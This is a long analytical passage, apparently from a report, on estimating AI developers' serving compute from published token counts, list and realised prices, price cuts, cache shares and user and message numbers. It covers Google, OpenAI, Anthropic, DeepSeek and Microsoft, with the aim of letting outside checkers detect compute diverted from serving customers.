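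DeepSeek also gave speeds for each stage. A server handled 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill, including cached ones, or 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. At those speeds, the day's input would have kept about 95 servers busy and the output about 131. Output was 22 per cent of the tokens but used 58 per cent of the chips. The total of 226 or 227 servers matches the reported average. This shows that the figures are consistent with each other, but it doesn't prove the account true, since they all come from DeepSeek.

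These figures give a more accurate formula for a checker who knows the mix of tokens:

chips = uncached input per second ÷ prefill speed + output per second ÷ decode speed

For DeepSeek's chips, the prefill speed was about 4,000 uncached tokens a second and the decode speed 1,850.

Counting operations alone would have underestimated the number of chips DeepSeek used by a factor of almost ten. With 37 billion active parameters, each token takes 74 billion operations, so the 434 billion uncached tokens would have needed only about 190 chips running at full theoretical speed. Attention explains part of the difference, and the rest comes mainly from slow memory, communication between chips and imperfect batches. The batches were still large. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a server in decode must have been generating about 700 answers at once.

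DeepSeek also moved chips between uses during the day. The Decoder reports that all the servers handled customers at peak hours, and that DeepSeek shifted some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell. On average, customers used 82 per cent of the peak number. A developer that honestly declared its peak of 2,224 chips as serving capacity would therefore leave a residual of 410. The chip time in that gap went to research, so a checker couldn't dismiss it as idleness. A declaration would have to give chip-hours for each use, because the same chip can serve customers and train a model on the same day.

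The revenue figure in the account is hypothetical. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the prices behind it: $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 per million other input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. At these prices, DeepSeek's revenue would have exceeded its costs by 545 per cent, a serving margin of about 85 per cent. Its real revenue was lower because V3 cost customers less than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night, but DeepSeek didn't say how much lower. It would have covered its chip costs if its real revenue was more than about 15 per cent of the theoretical amount.

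This gap shows how widely estimates based on revenue and on tokens can differ. If a checker had mistaken the theoretical $562,027 for real revenue and assumed a serving margin of 50 per cent, the revenue formula would have given about 5,850 chips, more than three times the number in use. If real revenue was a tenth of the theoretical amount, the same formula would have given 585. The token count, with the right speeds, gives about 1,800 regardless of what customers paid.

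### Cached and hidden tokens

Caching matters even more for agents than for DeepSeek's users, because an agent's software usually resends the whole history of the task to the model at each step. Suppose a coding agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The history ends at 100,000 tokens, but the developer counts 2.55 million input tokens over the whole task. If the cache works perfectly, the chips process only the 100,000 new tokens. The chips also take most of each request from the cache in a speed test that replays real coding sessions, described in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*.

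Cached tokens still take some chip time, because the chips have to fetch their keys and values for every token of the answer. But a developer whose customers move from chat to coding agents could report many times more tokens without needing many times more chips. A checker who converted the new total into chips at the old speed would overestimate how many chips were serving customers, and so would include chips that were doing something else.

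Hidden reasoning has the opposite effect. Many models now write long intermediate steps before they answer. Customers see few or none of these steps, but developers normally bill them as output, and the chips have to decode every token. If 5,000 reasoning tokens come before a 500-token answer, the chips decode 11 times as many tokens as the customer sees. The amount of reasoning also varies for a single model. GPT-6.1 Terra Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2026, is the same model as GPT-6.1 Terra with far more reasoning, and a typical request costs several times as much. A count of billed tokens includes this reasoning, but an estimate based on the number of users and the length of their conversations leaves it out.

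### The published counts

Google publishes the longest series of token counts. In May 2026, *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reported more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces", meaning all of Google's products. The other large developers publish figures only for their APIs or publish none, and Anthropic's stock-market filing contains no token count.

| Count | Announced | As published | Tokens a second |
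|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 4 million |
| | May 2025 | 480 trillion a month | 183 million |
| | July 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 373 million |
| | October 2025 | 1,300 trillion a month | 495 million |
| | May 2026 | 3,200 trillion a month | 1,220 million |
| Google, API only | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 117 million |
| | May 2026 | 19 billion a minute | 317 million |
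| | July 2026 | 22 billion a minute | 367 million |
| | October 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 533 million |
| OpenAI, API only | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 100 million |
| | Early 2026 | 15 billion a minute | 250 million |
| Microsoft, Foundry APIs | Mid-2025 | 500 trillion a year | 16 million |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | March 2025 | 776 billion in a day | 9 million |

Google's API figure covers the tokens that customers' own software sends and receives. Pichai (2025) gave figures for both the API and all Google products in October 2025, when the API handled about 307 trillion tokens a month, or 24 per cent of the total. The rest came mostly from products such as Search, where Google adds AI summaries that nobody pays for directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that API traffic rose 40 per cent in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens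 a minute. That is about 1,400 trillion a month, more than all of Google's products together had processed a year earlier.

The two counts also differ in how far outsiders can verify them. API customers pay by the token and keep their bills. Pichai said in July 2026 that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year, so a regulator could confirm a good part of the API traffic by asking a few hundred companies. Nobody outside Google has a record of the tokens in Search summaries.

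Part of Google's traffic is internal inference. Pichai said that Google's own AI tools for developers processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion by May. He didn't say whether the company-wide total includes these tokens. Three trillion tokens a day would be about 3 per cent of that total, but at 1,000 tokens a second per H100e, processing them would occupy about 35,000 H100e, twice as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. The token count for these tools excludes any inference for experiments or training data that doesn't go through them.

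Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Monthly API Calls* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as giving a figure of more than 6 billion tokens a minute. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute when it closed a $122 billion funding round in 2026. Neither figure includes ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that its Foundry service had processed over 500 trillion tokens "this year", apparently the financial year to June 2025. Foundry sells models from many developers, including OpenAI, so a checker who adds Microsoft's tokens to OpenAI's must also include the Microsoft chips that processed them. In July 2026, Microsoft said that the number of Foundry customers using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year had quadrupled, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. That suggests traffic grew rapidly, but it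 isn't enough to calculate a new total.

Companies publish these numbers to impress investors, so they have a reason to choose the widest definition. Of the companies in the table, only DeepSeek divided its total into cached input, other input and output. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also didn't say how much of their traffic went through large models and how much through small ones.

### From 1,300 trillion tokens to chips

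Google's total for autumn 2025 shows how much these gaps matter. It was 1,300 trillion tokens a month, or about 495 million a second. Google needs about 50,000 H100e to serve that many if each handles 10,000 tokens a second, and about 500,000 if each handles 1,000. The difference of 450,000 is roughly 28 times the number of chips that trained Llama 3 405B.

Both speeds can occur in practice. Epoch AI calculates that Blackwell racks handle about 20,000 tokens a second per H100e when requests are short and the racks are full. If the racks did useful work only half the time, the average would be about 10,000. A medium-sized model, large batches and plenty of input for each token of output all help reach this speed. Small models and services that take most of their input from a cache could go well beyond it.

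A speed of 1,000 tokens a second per chip is typical of a service that writes a lot and reads little. Suppose customers ask short questions that need long reasoning, so that the chips write two tokens for every one they read. At the speeds DeepSeek measured for reading and writing, the average would be about 2,500. If the developer kept enough chips for its busiest hour, and so they did useful work only half the time, the average would drop to 1,250. A somewhat larger model, or smaller batches to give customers faster answers, would bring it below 1,000.

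DeepSeek's overall average of 4,950 gives an intermediate estimate of about 100,000 H100e. Google's traffic probably contains more input per output token than DeepSeek's did. With eight input tokens per output token, as in Epoch AI's basic request, and the same share of cached input, serving Google's traffic at DeepSeek's speeds would have taken about 77,000 H100e. Many of Google's tokens also come from Search summaries, which don't require its largest models. The true number for 2025 was therefore more likely near the low end of the range than the high end, although Google has published too little to rule out either.

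The available token count for OpenAI covers only its API, which handled about 100 million tokens a second in October 2025. Serving that volume takes 10,000 H100e at the fast speed or 100,000 at the slow one. The revenue method gives about 656,000 H100e for all of OpenAI's serving compute over roughly the same months, so even at the slow speed the API would account for only 15 per cent of the total. The rest would have to come from ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products, for which OpenAI publishes no token count.

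### How quickly the speeds go out of date

DeepSeek's figures come from early 2025, and using them for new hardware would overestimate the number of chips that customers need. An H800 in DeepSeek's service would have generated about 400 output tokens a second on requests with 8,000 uncached input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 generates about 5,600 a second on the same requests, with a model that has a similar number of active parameters. That is 14 times as many, although a GB200 counts as only 2.5 H100e. Part of the difference is because Epoch AI modelled a rack at full load while DeepSeek measured a working service, but much of it probably reflects real progress.

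The H100e is a poor unit for such comparisons because it leaves out memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists memory speeds of 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100 and 4.8 for its successor, the H200. Both chips count as one H100e because they have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 can decode about 43 per cent more tokens a second when memory is the limit. A count of H100e also leaves out two advantages of newer racks, which do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit and connect more chips closely.

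An entry from November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives an idea of the overall effect. Using an index that includes memory and the links between chips, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do about 77 per cent more of this work than a year before. Suppose again that a developer declares 500,000 H100e for serving and a checker concludes that its customers need 350,000. If the checker used year-old speeds, the customers may need only about 198,000, and the checker would have counted as serving another 152,000 H100e that could be doing something else.

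Software can change the speed even faster than hardware can. SemiAnalysis reports that after the release of DeepSeek V4, engineers at the chip maker AMD made the model run more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days. This is an extreme case because the software barely worked at the start. Established services improve too. Pichai said in July 2026 that better engineering and hardware had cut the cost of answers in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, to the lowest level since its launch.

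Larger models, however, usually need more compute for each token, and V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. Outsiders can look up the size of an open model like V4 Pro and test its speed on rented chips. A developer that wanted to hide a diversion of compute could claim that its closed model was large and slow, and outsiders would have little except the model's price to check the claim against. Epoch AI used prices to judge that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token, but the judgment depends on a guess that OpenAI keeps half of the price as margin while Moonshot sells close to cost.

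## Evidence from prices and discounts

Where a developer publishes its revenue but no token count, as Anthropic does, a checker can estimate the tokens from the price:

tokens processed = revenue ÷ realised price

A checker can estimate how many tokens a developer served by dividing its revenue by the realised price, which is the average amount it earns per token after discounts and free use. The checker then converts the tokens into chips, using speeds like those DeepSeek measured. This method doesn't depend on how the developer divides its compute bill, but outsiders rarely know the realised price. They can look up list prices, but these apply only to API customers, since most subscribers pay a flat monthly fee.

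### A blended price

In June 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, by the software engineer Woolf (2026), lists its launch prices as $5 per million input tokens, $30 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million cached input tokens. To get a single price, the checker multiplies each price by that token type's share of the traffic and adds the results. The table does this for two invented mixes, one typical of chat and one of coding agents.

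| | Chat | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 60% × $5 = $3.00 | 4% × $5 = $0.20 |
| Cached input | 20% × $0.50 = $0.10 | 95% × $0.50 = $0.475 |
| Output | 20% × $30 = $6.00 | 1% × $30 = $0.30 |
| Blended price per million tokens | $9.10 | $0.975 |

Revenue of $100 million a month therefore implies 11 trillion tokens if the customers chat and 103 trillion if they run coding agents.

The chip counts differ much less, and in the opposite direction. At DeepSeek's speeds of 4,000 new input tokens or 1,850 output tokens a second per chip, the chat traffic needs about 1,080 chips and the coding traffic about 600. A checker who applied DeepSeek's overall average of 4,950 tokens a second per chip to the coding traffic would get 7,900 chips, 13 times as many.

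Most of this error comes from the cache. In the next table, output stays at 1 per cent of tokens and revenue at $100 million a month, and only the share of input that comes from the cache changes.

| Share of input from the cache | Blended price per million | Tokens a month | Chips at DeepSeek's speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.25 | 19 trillion | 1,830 |
| 50% | $3.02 | 33 trillion | 1,630 |
| 80% | $1.69 | 59 trillion | 1,240 |
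| 90% | $1.24 | 81 trillion | 930 |
| 99% | $0.84 | 119 trillion | 360 |

Down the table, the token estimate rises sixfold and the chip estimate falls by four fifths, because customers pay for cached tokens that take almost no computing. The real fall in chips would be smaller, because cached tokens still take some chip time. Woolf writes that between 90 and 100 per cent of coding agents' input comes from the cache. Even a change from 90 to 99 per cent alters the token estimate by almost half and the chip estimate by more than half.

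These chip counts are all too low for a model like Sol. At $2 an hour, 1,080 chips cost $1.6 million a month, which would leave OpenAI a serving margin of 98 per cent. With a margin of 50 per cent, the revenue formula gives about 34,000 chips for the same $100 million of revenue. Sol is probably much larger and slower than DeepSeek's model, customers pay less than the list price, and some chips are idle at night. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much each of these contributes to the gap, so a checker couldn't treat the 33,000-chip difference as evidence of diversion.

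### Why customers don't pay the list price

Developers sell the same model at several prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for a larger model released in September, lists half price for batch requests, which customers submit in bulk and wait for. Fast mode costs double, and prompts of more than 272,000 tokens double the input price and raise the output price by half. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, also includes an "Ultrafast" service at six times the standard rate. A million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra can therefore cost from $25 to $300.

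Large customers also negotiate prices. Anthropic's *Pricing* mentions negotiated discounts and private offers but doesn't give their size. If a developer earns a quarter of its revenue from batch requests at half price, a quarter from large customers at 30 per cent off, and the rest at full price, it has sold 36 per cent more tokens than its revenue would imply at list prices.

Anthropic's bills to these customers could mislead a regulator trying to count tokens. When customers buy through Amazon's marketplace, Anthropic subtracts the discount from the price of their usage and converts the result into "Claude Consumption Units" of one cent each. Two companies that process the same number of tokens can therefore have different numbers of units on their bills. To count tokens, the regulator would need the underlying usage records.

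In a committed-spend contract, the customer promises to spend a certain amount, usually in return for a discount. A company that commits to $10 million but uses only $7 million worth of tokens may still owe the other $3 million, which is revenue that required no computing. This may matter little for Anthropic, because Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, which suggests that few have made binding commitments.

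Some charges aren't for tokens. Anthropic bills $10 per thousand web searches and $0.08 an hour for running an agent on its servers. In its example of an hour-long coding session with caching, the hourly charge is 19 per cent of a $0.43 bill. Dividing the whole bill by a token price would therefore overestimate the number of tokens processed.

Promotional prices can last longer than planned. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 5 in June at temporary prices of $2 for input and $10 for output, then made them permanent in August. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol on 21 August for three months. In late August, OpenAI's *Flagship models* gave 21 November as the earliest end of the promotion, but by November it gave 30 November. A checker needs the prices from every week of the period, and a developer's current price list may no longer show the earlier ones.

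Sales through other companies' clouds add two more complications. Amazon and Google set their own prices for the Claude models they run, so Anthropic's list may not apply. The revenue figure also has to match the price. Anthropic books the customer's whole payment, so the checker should divide all of it by the price the customer paid. According to the company's stock-market filing, quoted by Haranas (2026) in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about 17 per cent of the half-year's revenue. A checker who subtracted the fees first would miss about a sixth of the tokens. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances had told Axios in September that reporting revenue net of partners' shares would lower it by only 6 to 10 per cent. The two figures may cover different sets of partners, but the one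 from the filing is more reliable.

The largest error probably comes from not knowing which models customers use. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, costs exactly a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra for input, output and cached input. With the chat mix, $100 million of revenue from Astra alone represents 6 trillion tokens. If $10 million of it came from Luna instead, the total would be 67 trillion. The number of chips needed would rise much less because Luna is smaller, but OpenAI doesn't publish either model's size.

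Outsiders sometimes estimate model mixes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that publishes how many tokens pass through it to each model. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, puts OpenRouter at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's tokens, which seems too high. The same report says that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes 25 trillion tokens a day, about nine times as many as OpenRouter. OpenRouter would then handle about 85 trillion a month, less than 3 per cent of what Google alone reported in May. Activant also notes that OpenRouter's users are mostly start-ups and people trying out models, while large companies tend to buy from the big clouds.

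### The price cuts of 2026

List prices fell quickly in the second half of 2026. The table lists the main cuts from Woolf's timeline and shows their effect on the blended price of each mix.

| Date | Model | Input / output / cached input, $ per million | Chat | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 / 0.10 to 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 | −80% | −80% |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 / 30 / 0.50 to 4 / 20 / 0.40 | −29% | −24% |
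| 1 September | Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | 10 / 50 / 1 to 10 / 50 / 0.25 | −1% | −39% |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 4 / 20 / 0.40 to 2 / 10 / 0.20 | −50% | −50% |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 to 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 | −55% | −53% |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 to 4 / 20 / 0.20 | −20% | −41% |
| 29 September | GPT-6 Sol to 6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 to 2 / 10 / 0.10 | −1% | −26% |

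The announced size of a price cut can be misleading. OpenAI described the August cut to Sol as 20 per cent, but the output price fell by a third. In September, Anthropic cut only the cached input price of Fable, which hardly affects chat but matters a great deal for agents. Woolf estimates that this made Fable 70 to 75 per cent cheaper for coding, reasoning that cached input is 96 to 99 per cent of token spending. That figure is plausible as a share of tokens but too high as a share of spending. In the coding mix, cached input is 95 per cent of the tokens and about half of the bill, so the saving is 39 per cent.

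From June to the end of September, the blended price of OpenAI's Sol models for coding agents fell by 72 per cent. Revenue of $100 million would have implied 103 trillion tokens at the first price and 364 trillion at the last. Woolf also cites figures from Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many developers' models. By October, Vercel's customers were paying 43 per cent as much per token as in April. This figure is closer to a realised price than any list price is, but it covers only Vercel's customers and reflects changes in their choice of models as well as price cuts.

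### What a price cut reveals about cost

The largest cut was to GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI announced on 26 June and reduced in price by 80 per cent on 30 July. Such cuts often come months after a launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI attributed the cut to efficiency. According to its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), it had used Sol to rewrite kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chips, and this and related work lowered serving costs by 20 per cent. Sol had also improved the draft model used in speculative decoding, which made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient.

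Together, these gains reduce costs by about 30 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70), far less than the 80 per cent cut. OpenAI says that better load balancing (spreading requests more evenly across its chips) also reduced costs "dramatically", but gives no number. Efficiency is also unlikely to explain the whole cut because the other models' prices fell much less or not at all. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes the savings as coming from the whole system, but announces a cut of only 20 per cent for Terra, the middle model, and none for Sol. Luna may have gained more than the others, but OpenAI didn't say so.

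Competition is the other common explanation. Axios points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode* adds that Microsoft was promoting its own models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's. Woolf notes that Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost without the cut. This explanation is compatible with OpenAI's, since a company can save on computing and also accept a lower margin.

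How much margin OpenAI gave up depends on a number that it hasn't published. If the cost of serving Luna fell by 30 per cent, these are the margins after the cut for three possible margins before it:

| Serving margin before the cut | Serving margin after it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 65% |
| 71% | 0% |
| 50% | −74% |

The published prices are the same in all three cases, but in the last one OpenAI would spend $1.74 on computing for every dollar that Luna's customers pay.

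Rolfes (2026) made this point ten days before the cut in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analysis for the research firm PitchBook, writing that better economics and a subsidy are "indistinguishable on a sheet". Rolfes still tried to tell them apart by estimating that a leading model costs $6 to $8 to serve per million output tokens. By that estimate, OpenAI was already losing money on Luna at $6, and at $1.20 it would be spending almost six times what it charged. But Rolfes used the same cost for every model, and a small model is much cheaper to run than a large one. Rolfes also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their premium prices, and wrote that a cut of 15 per cent or more to a leading model by the end of August would mean a price war. OpenAI cut Sol by more than that on 21 August.

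Later price cuts came with similar explanations. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited better inference and caching for the September prices. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less compute than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. If these prices cover costs, efficiency must have improved a good deal, because chips were becoming more expensive. *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) finds that Anthropic paid up to $13 per chip-hour for some short-term capacity.

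A developer may also have good reasons to sell at a loss. Rolfes argues that Meta prices its Muse Spark model near or below cost because the company earns its money from advertising. A company that has already committed to paying for its chips, as Anthropic has, gains from selling idle capacity at any price above the cost of electricity. In either case, revenue would account for only some of the chips serving customers, and the rest could look as if they had been diverted.

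### When competition brings prices close to costs

If competition forced every seller to charge little more than its costs, a checker could estimate serving costs from list prices. The market for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, comes closest to this. Any company can rent chips and sell access to such a model without having paid to develop it. The companies that host these models also use similar software. Activant reports that a specialised system is only about 10 per cent better than free software at running an unmodified model. So a host that charged far more than its costs would soon lose customers to another.

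Tunguz, a venture investor, estimates that a host running a model with 552 billion parameters on Nvidia's GB300 racks pays $9 a year for each watt of computing capacity and charges customers $15, a serving margin of 40 per cent. Tunguz warns of a "meaningful error" in these figures. Revenue of $100 million a month would pay for 55,000 H100e at $2 an hour if the true margin were 20 per cent, and 27,000 if it were 60 per cent.

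Even this benchmark has problems. The $9 figure reflects older contracts, and new ones lasting four or five years cost $20 to $25 per watt, so a host that rented chips now would lose money at $15. Unmodified models can also be a small part of a host's business. At Fireworks, 95 per cent of tokens come from models adapted to particular customers, who can't switch as easily. An open model's original developer may also charge much more than its costs, as DeepSeek did with its list prices in early 2025.

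Competition from open models seems to limit what developers charge for small closed ones. DeepSeek released V4 Flash, an open-weight model, in April 2026 at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cached input. With the chat mix, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 13 times as much as V4 Flash at launch and 2.6 times as much after the July price cut. Its replacement, GPT-6 Luna, cost only 15 per cent more than V4 Flash.

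Price is the least reliable guide to cost for the largest closed models. GPT-6 Astra's price was over a hundred times V4 Flash's, and outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is computing cost and how much is profit. Customers may pay more for a model that fails less often. Rolfes assumes that each failed attempt at a task costs a company $17 in staff time. If Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds nine times out of ten and Muse Spark three times out of four, a completed task costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark, although the tokens for one attempt with Opus cost almost five times as much. The success rates are assumptions, but savings of this kind can let a company keep a large markup despite competition. Activant found that OpenRouter's users mostly chose the most capable models even when cheaper ones offered better value.

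Having several sellers doesn't help if they all charge the developer's price. Amazon also sells OpenAI's models, and it made the same price cuts to Luna and Terra on the same day as OpenAI, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

By the start of December, OpenAI and Anthropic were charging identical input and output prices for their large, medium and small models: $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 (with prompts of up to 100,000 tokens). The companies have different models and chips, so their costs are unlikely to match so exactly. More probably, each was watching the other's price list.

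## Evidence from user numbers, free tiers and subscriptions

Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and most of the others pay a fixed monthly fee however much they use it. For products like this, a checker can start from the number of users instead of the price:

chips serving users = users × messages per user per second × tokens per message × chip-seconds per token

A chip-second is one chip working for one second. If 100 million people each send 10 messages a day and each message takes one chip-second, the service needs about 11,600 chips on average.

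### ChatGPT's messages

The best figures for the first two factors come from OpenAI's researchers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or 3.7 messages per person per day. For late June it gives an exact count of 2,627 million messages a day, about 30,400 a second. That count includes free and paid individual plans but not business or university plans.

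The table's three figures for tokens per message are guesses. A 500-token answer has about 375 English words. For speed, the table uses DeepSeek's measurements of 4,000 new input tokens or 1,850 output tokens per second per chip.

| Type of message | New input tokens | Output tokens | Chip-seconds per message | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 300 | 0.29 | 8,700 |
| Longer answer | 1,000 | 500 | 0.52 | 15,800 |
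| Longer answer with hidden reasoning | 1,000 | 5,500 | 3.22 | 98,000 |

The highest result is 11 times the lowest for the same users and number of messages. A checker also can't assume that different developers' customers send similar messages. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while a study of Claude that they cite found that 33 per cent of work-related conversations did.

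More recent figures are less complete. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had reached more than a billion active users, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026). The latest message count is from August 2025, when Samaa TV reported that users were sending over 3 billion messages a day across all plans. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. At the same rate per person, a billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day.

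OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that users send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up. If every user's messages increased by that much, the total would be 6.4 billion a day. With the "longer answer" from the table, ChatGPT would then need 26,000 to 39,000 chips at DeepSeek's speeds.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts multimedia, such as making or analysing images, at 7.8 per cent of messages. If each of these took ten times as much compute as a text message, they would raise total compute by 70 per cent. Newer chips reduce the compute needed per token. SemiAnalysis writes that Blackwell chips can produce 30 times as many tokens a second as the previous generation did a year earlier, or about 12 times as many per H100e.

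### Users who run agents

The number of tokens per request matters most once some users run agents. Agents can need up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). The difference in compute is smaller because many of these tokens come from the cache. The 50-step coding task described earlier involves 2.55 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. If the model wrote a quarter of those 100,000, the task takes about 32 chip-seconds at DeepSeek's speeds, or 62 times the compute of the longer answer in the table.

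Sacra reports that OpenAI's coding and work products had 20 million weekly users in August 2026, about 2 per cent of a billion. The next table shows how many chips these users would need if they all ran such tasks every day.

| Tasks per user per day | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 37,000 |
| 20 | 149,000 |

At five tasks a day each, these 20 million people would need more chips than the 4.3 billion ordinary messages. OpenAI's own workforce is an extreme case. Agents in its coding product, Codex, produce 99.8 per cent of the output tokens used inside the company, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026).

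OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports message data that exclude Codex as well as business and education plans. A checker can therefore know the number of ChatGPT users to within perhaps 10 or 20 per cent and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the number of chips, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents run or for how long.

### What free users cost

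ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and about 50 million subscribers, so roughly 94 per cent of its users paid nothing. Free users' share of the compute is much smaller. Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion for 2025, and the report cited earlier put the cost of serving paying users at $4.5 billion. The other $3.9 billion, or 46 per cent, probably went mostly to free users, although it also includes products that earned very little, such as Sora 2. At $2 per H100e-hour, $3.9 billion would pay for an average of 223,000 H100e over the year.

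If 94 per cent of the 700 million users in mid-2025 were also free users, each free user cost OpenAI about $6 a year, which pays for about three hours on one H100e. At 3.7 messages a day, that is nearly 8 chip-seconds per message, 15 times as much as the "longer answer" in the first table. Larger models, longer reasoning, images and idle chips may account for the difference, or the $3.9 billion may include compute that didn't serve users.

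To pass off 150,000 diverted H100e as free service at three H100e-hours per user per year, a developer would have to invent about 440 million users. Surveys and web traffic data would probably show that those users don't exist. The developer could more easily claim that each real user needs two thirds more compute, because outsiders can't check that.

Free users have started to bring in some money. According to Sacra, OpenAI's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026, and its inference costs were on track to reach $14.1 billion for the year. If free users still account for 46 per cent of those costs, advertising covers about 15 per cent of the cost of serving them.

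Google and Meta don't seem to have published comparable costs. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, but that count includes people who open the app only once a month, so it can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly users. Meta's advertising revenue would be about the same if its assistant used twice as many chips.

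### Where companies book the cost

A checker who uses a serving margin also has to know whether it counts the cost of serving free users. In an online discussion, bfirsh, who runs an inference company, writes that companies usually book this under sales and marketing, as a cost of winning customers. Another commenter there reports seeing companies assign part of it to research when the users' data are useful for research. A reader's comment at Obsolete, however, quotes a report that OpenAI includes free users in its cost of sales. These comments are not strong evidence of how companies account for free use.

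The audited accounts that Zitron published are more useful. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft only $527 million under sales and marketing, enough for about 30,000 H100e. Unless other cloud companies served most of the free users, OpenAI must have booked most of the cost of serving them elsewhere. The obvious place is cost of revenue, which was $7.5 billion, $3 billion more than the reported cost of serving paying users. But if cost of revenue also includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, about $2.6 billion, only about $0.4 billion is left for free users.

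The estimate depends heavily on whether the margin used includes free users. OpenAI's "compute margin" covers only paying users, so a checker who applied it to the company's 2025 revenue would leave out most of the 223,000 H100e. If a margin already includes free users, adding a separate estimate for them would count them twice.

### Assistants built into other products

Some tokens, such as those in Google's AI search summaries, are not sold by the token or through a subscription. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, according to TechRound, or 159,000 a second. If half of them produce an AI summary, and the model reads 2,000 new tokens from web pages and writes 200 for each summary, Google would need about 48,000 chips running at DeepSeek's speeds. A small model might need a tenth as many, and Google could save more by reusing answers to common questions.

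Google would show advertisements next to most of these searches anyway, so its revenue doesn't show how many summaries it generates. In May 2026, 74 per cent of Google's tokens didn't go through the API, and a checker who looked only at API revenue would miss most of them. Bajarin (2026) makes the same point for investors in *The Inference Payback*, warning that token volumes can grow quickly while much of the demand is free, discounted or internal.

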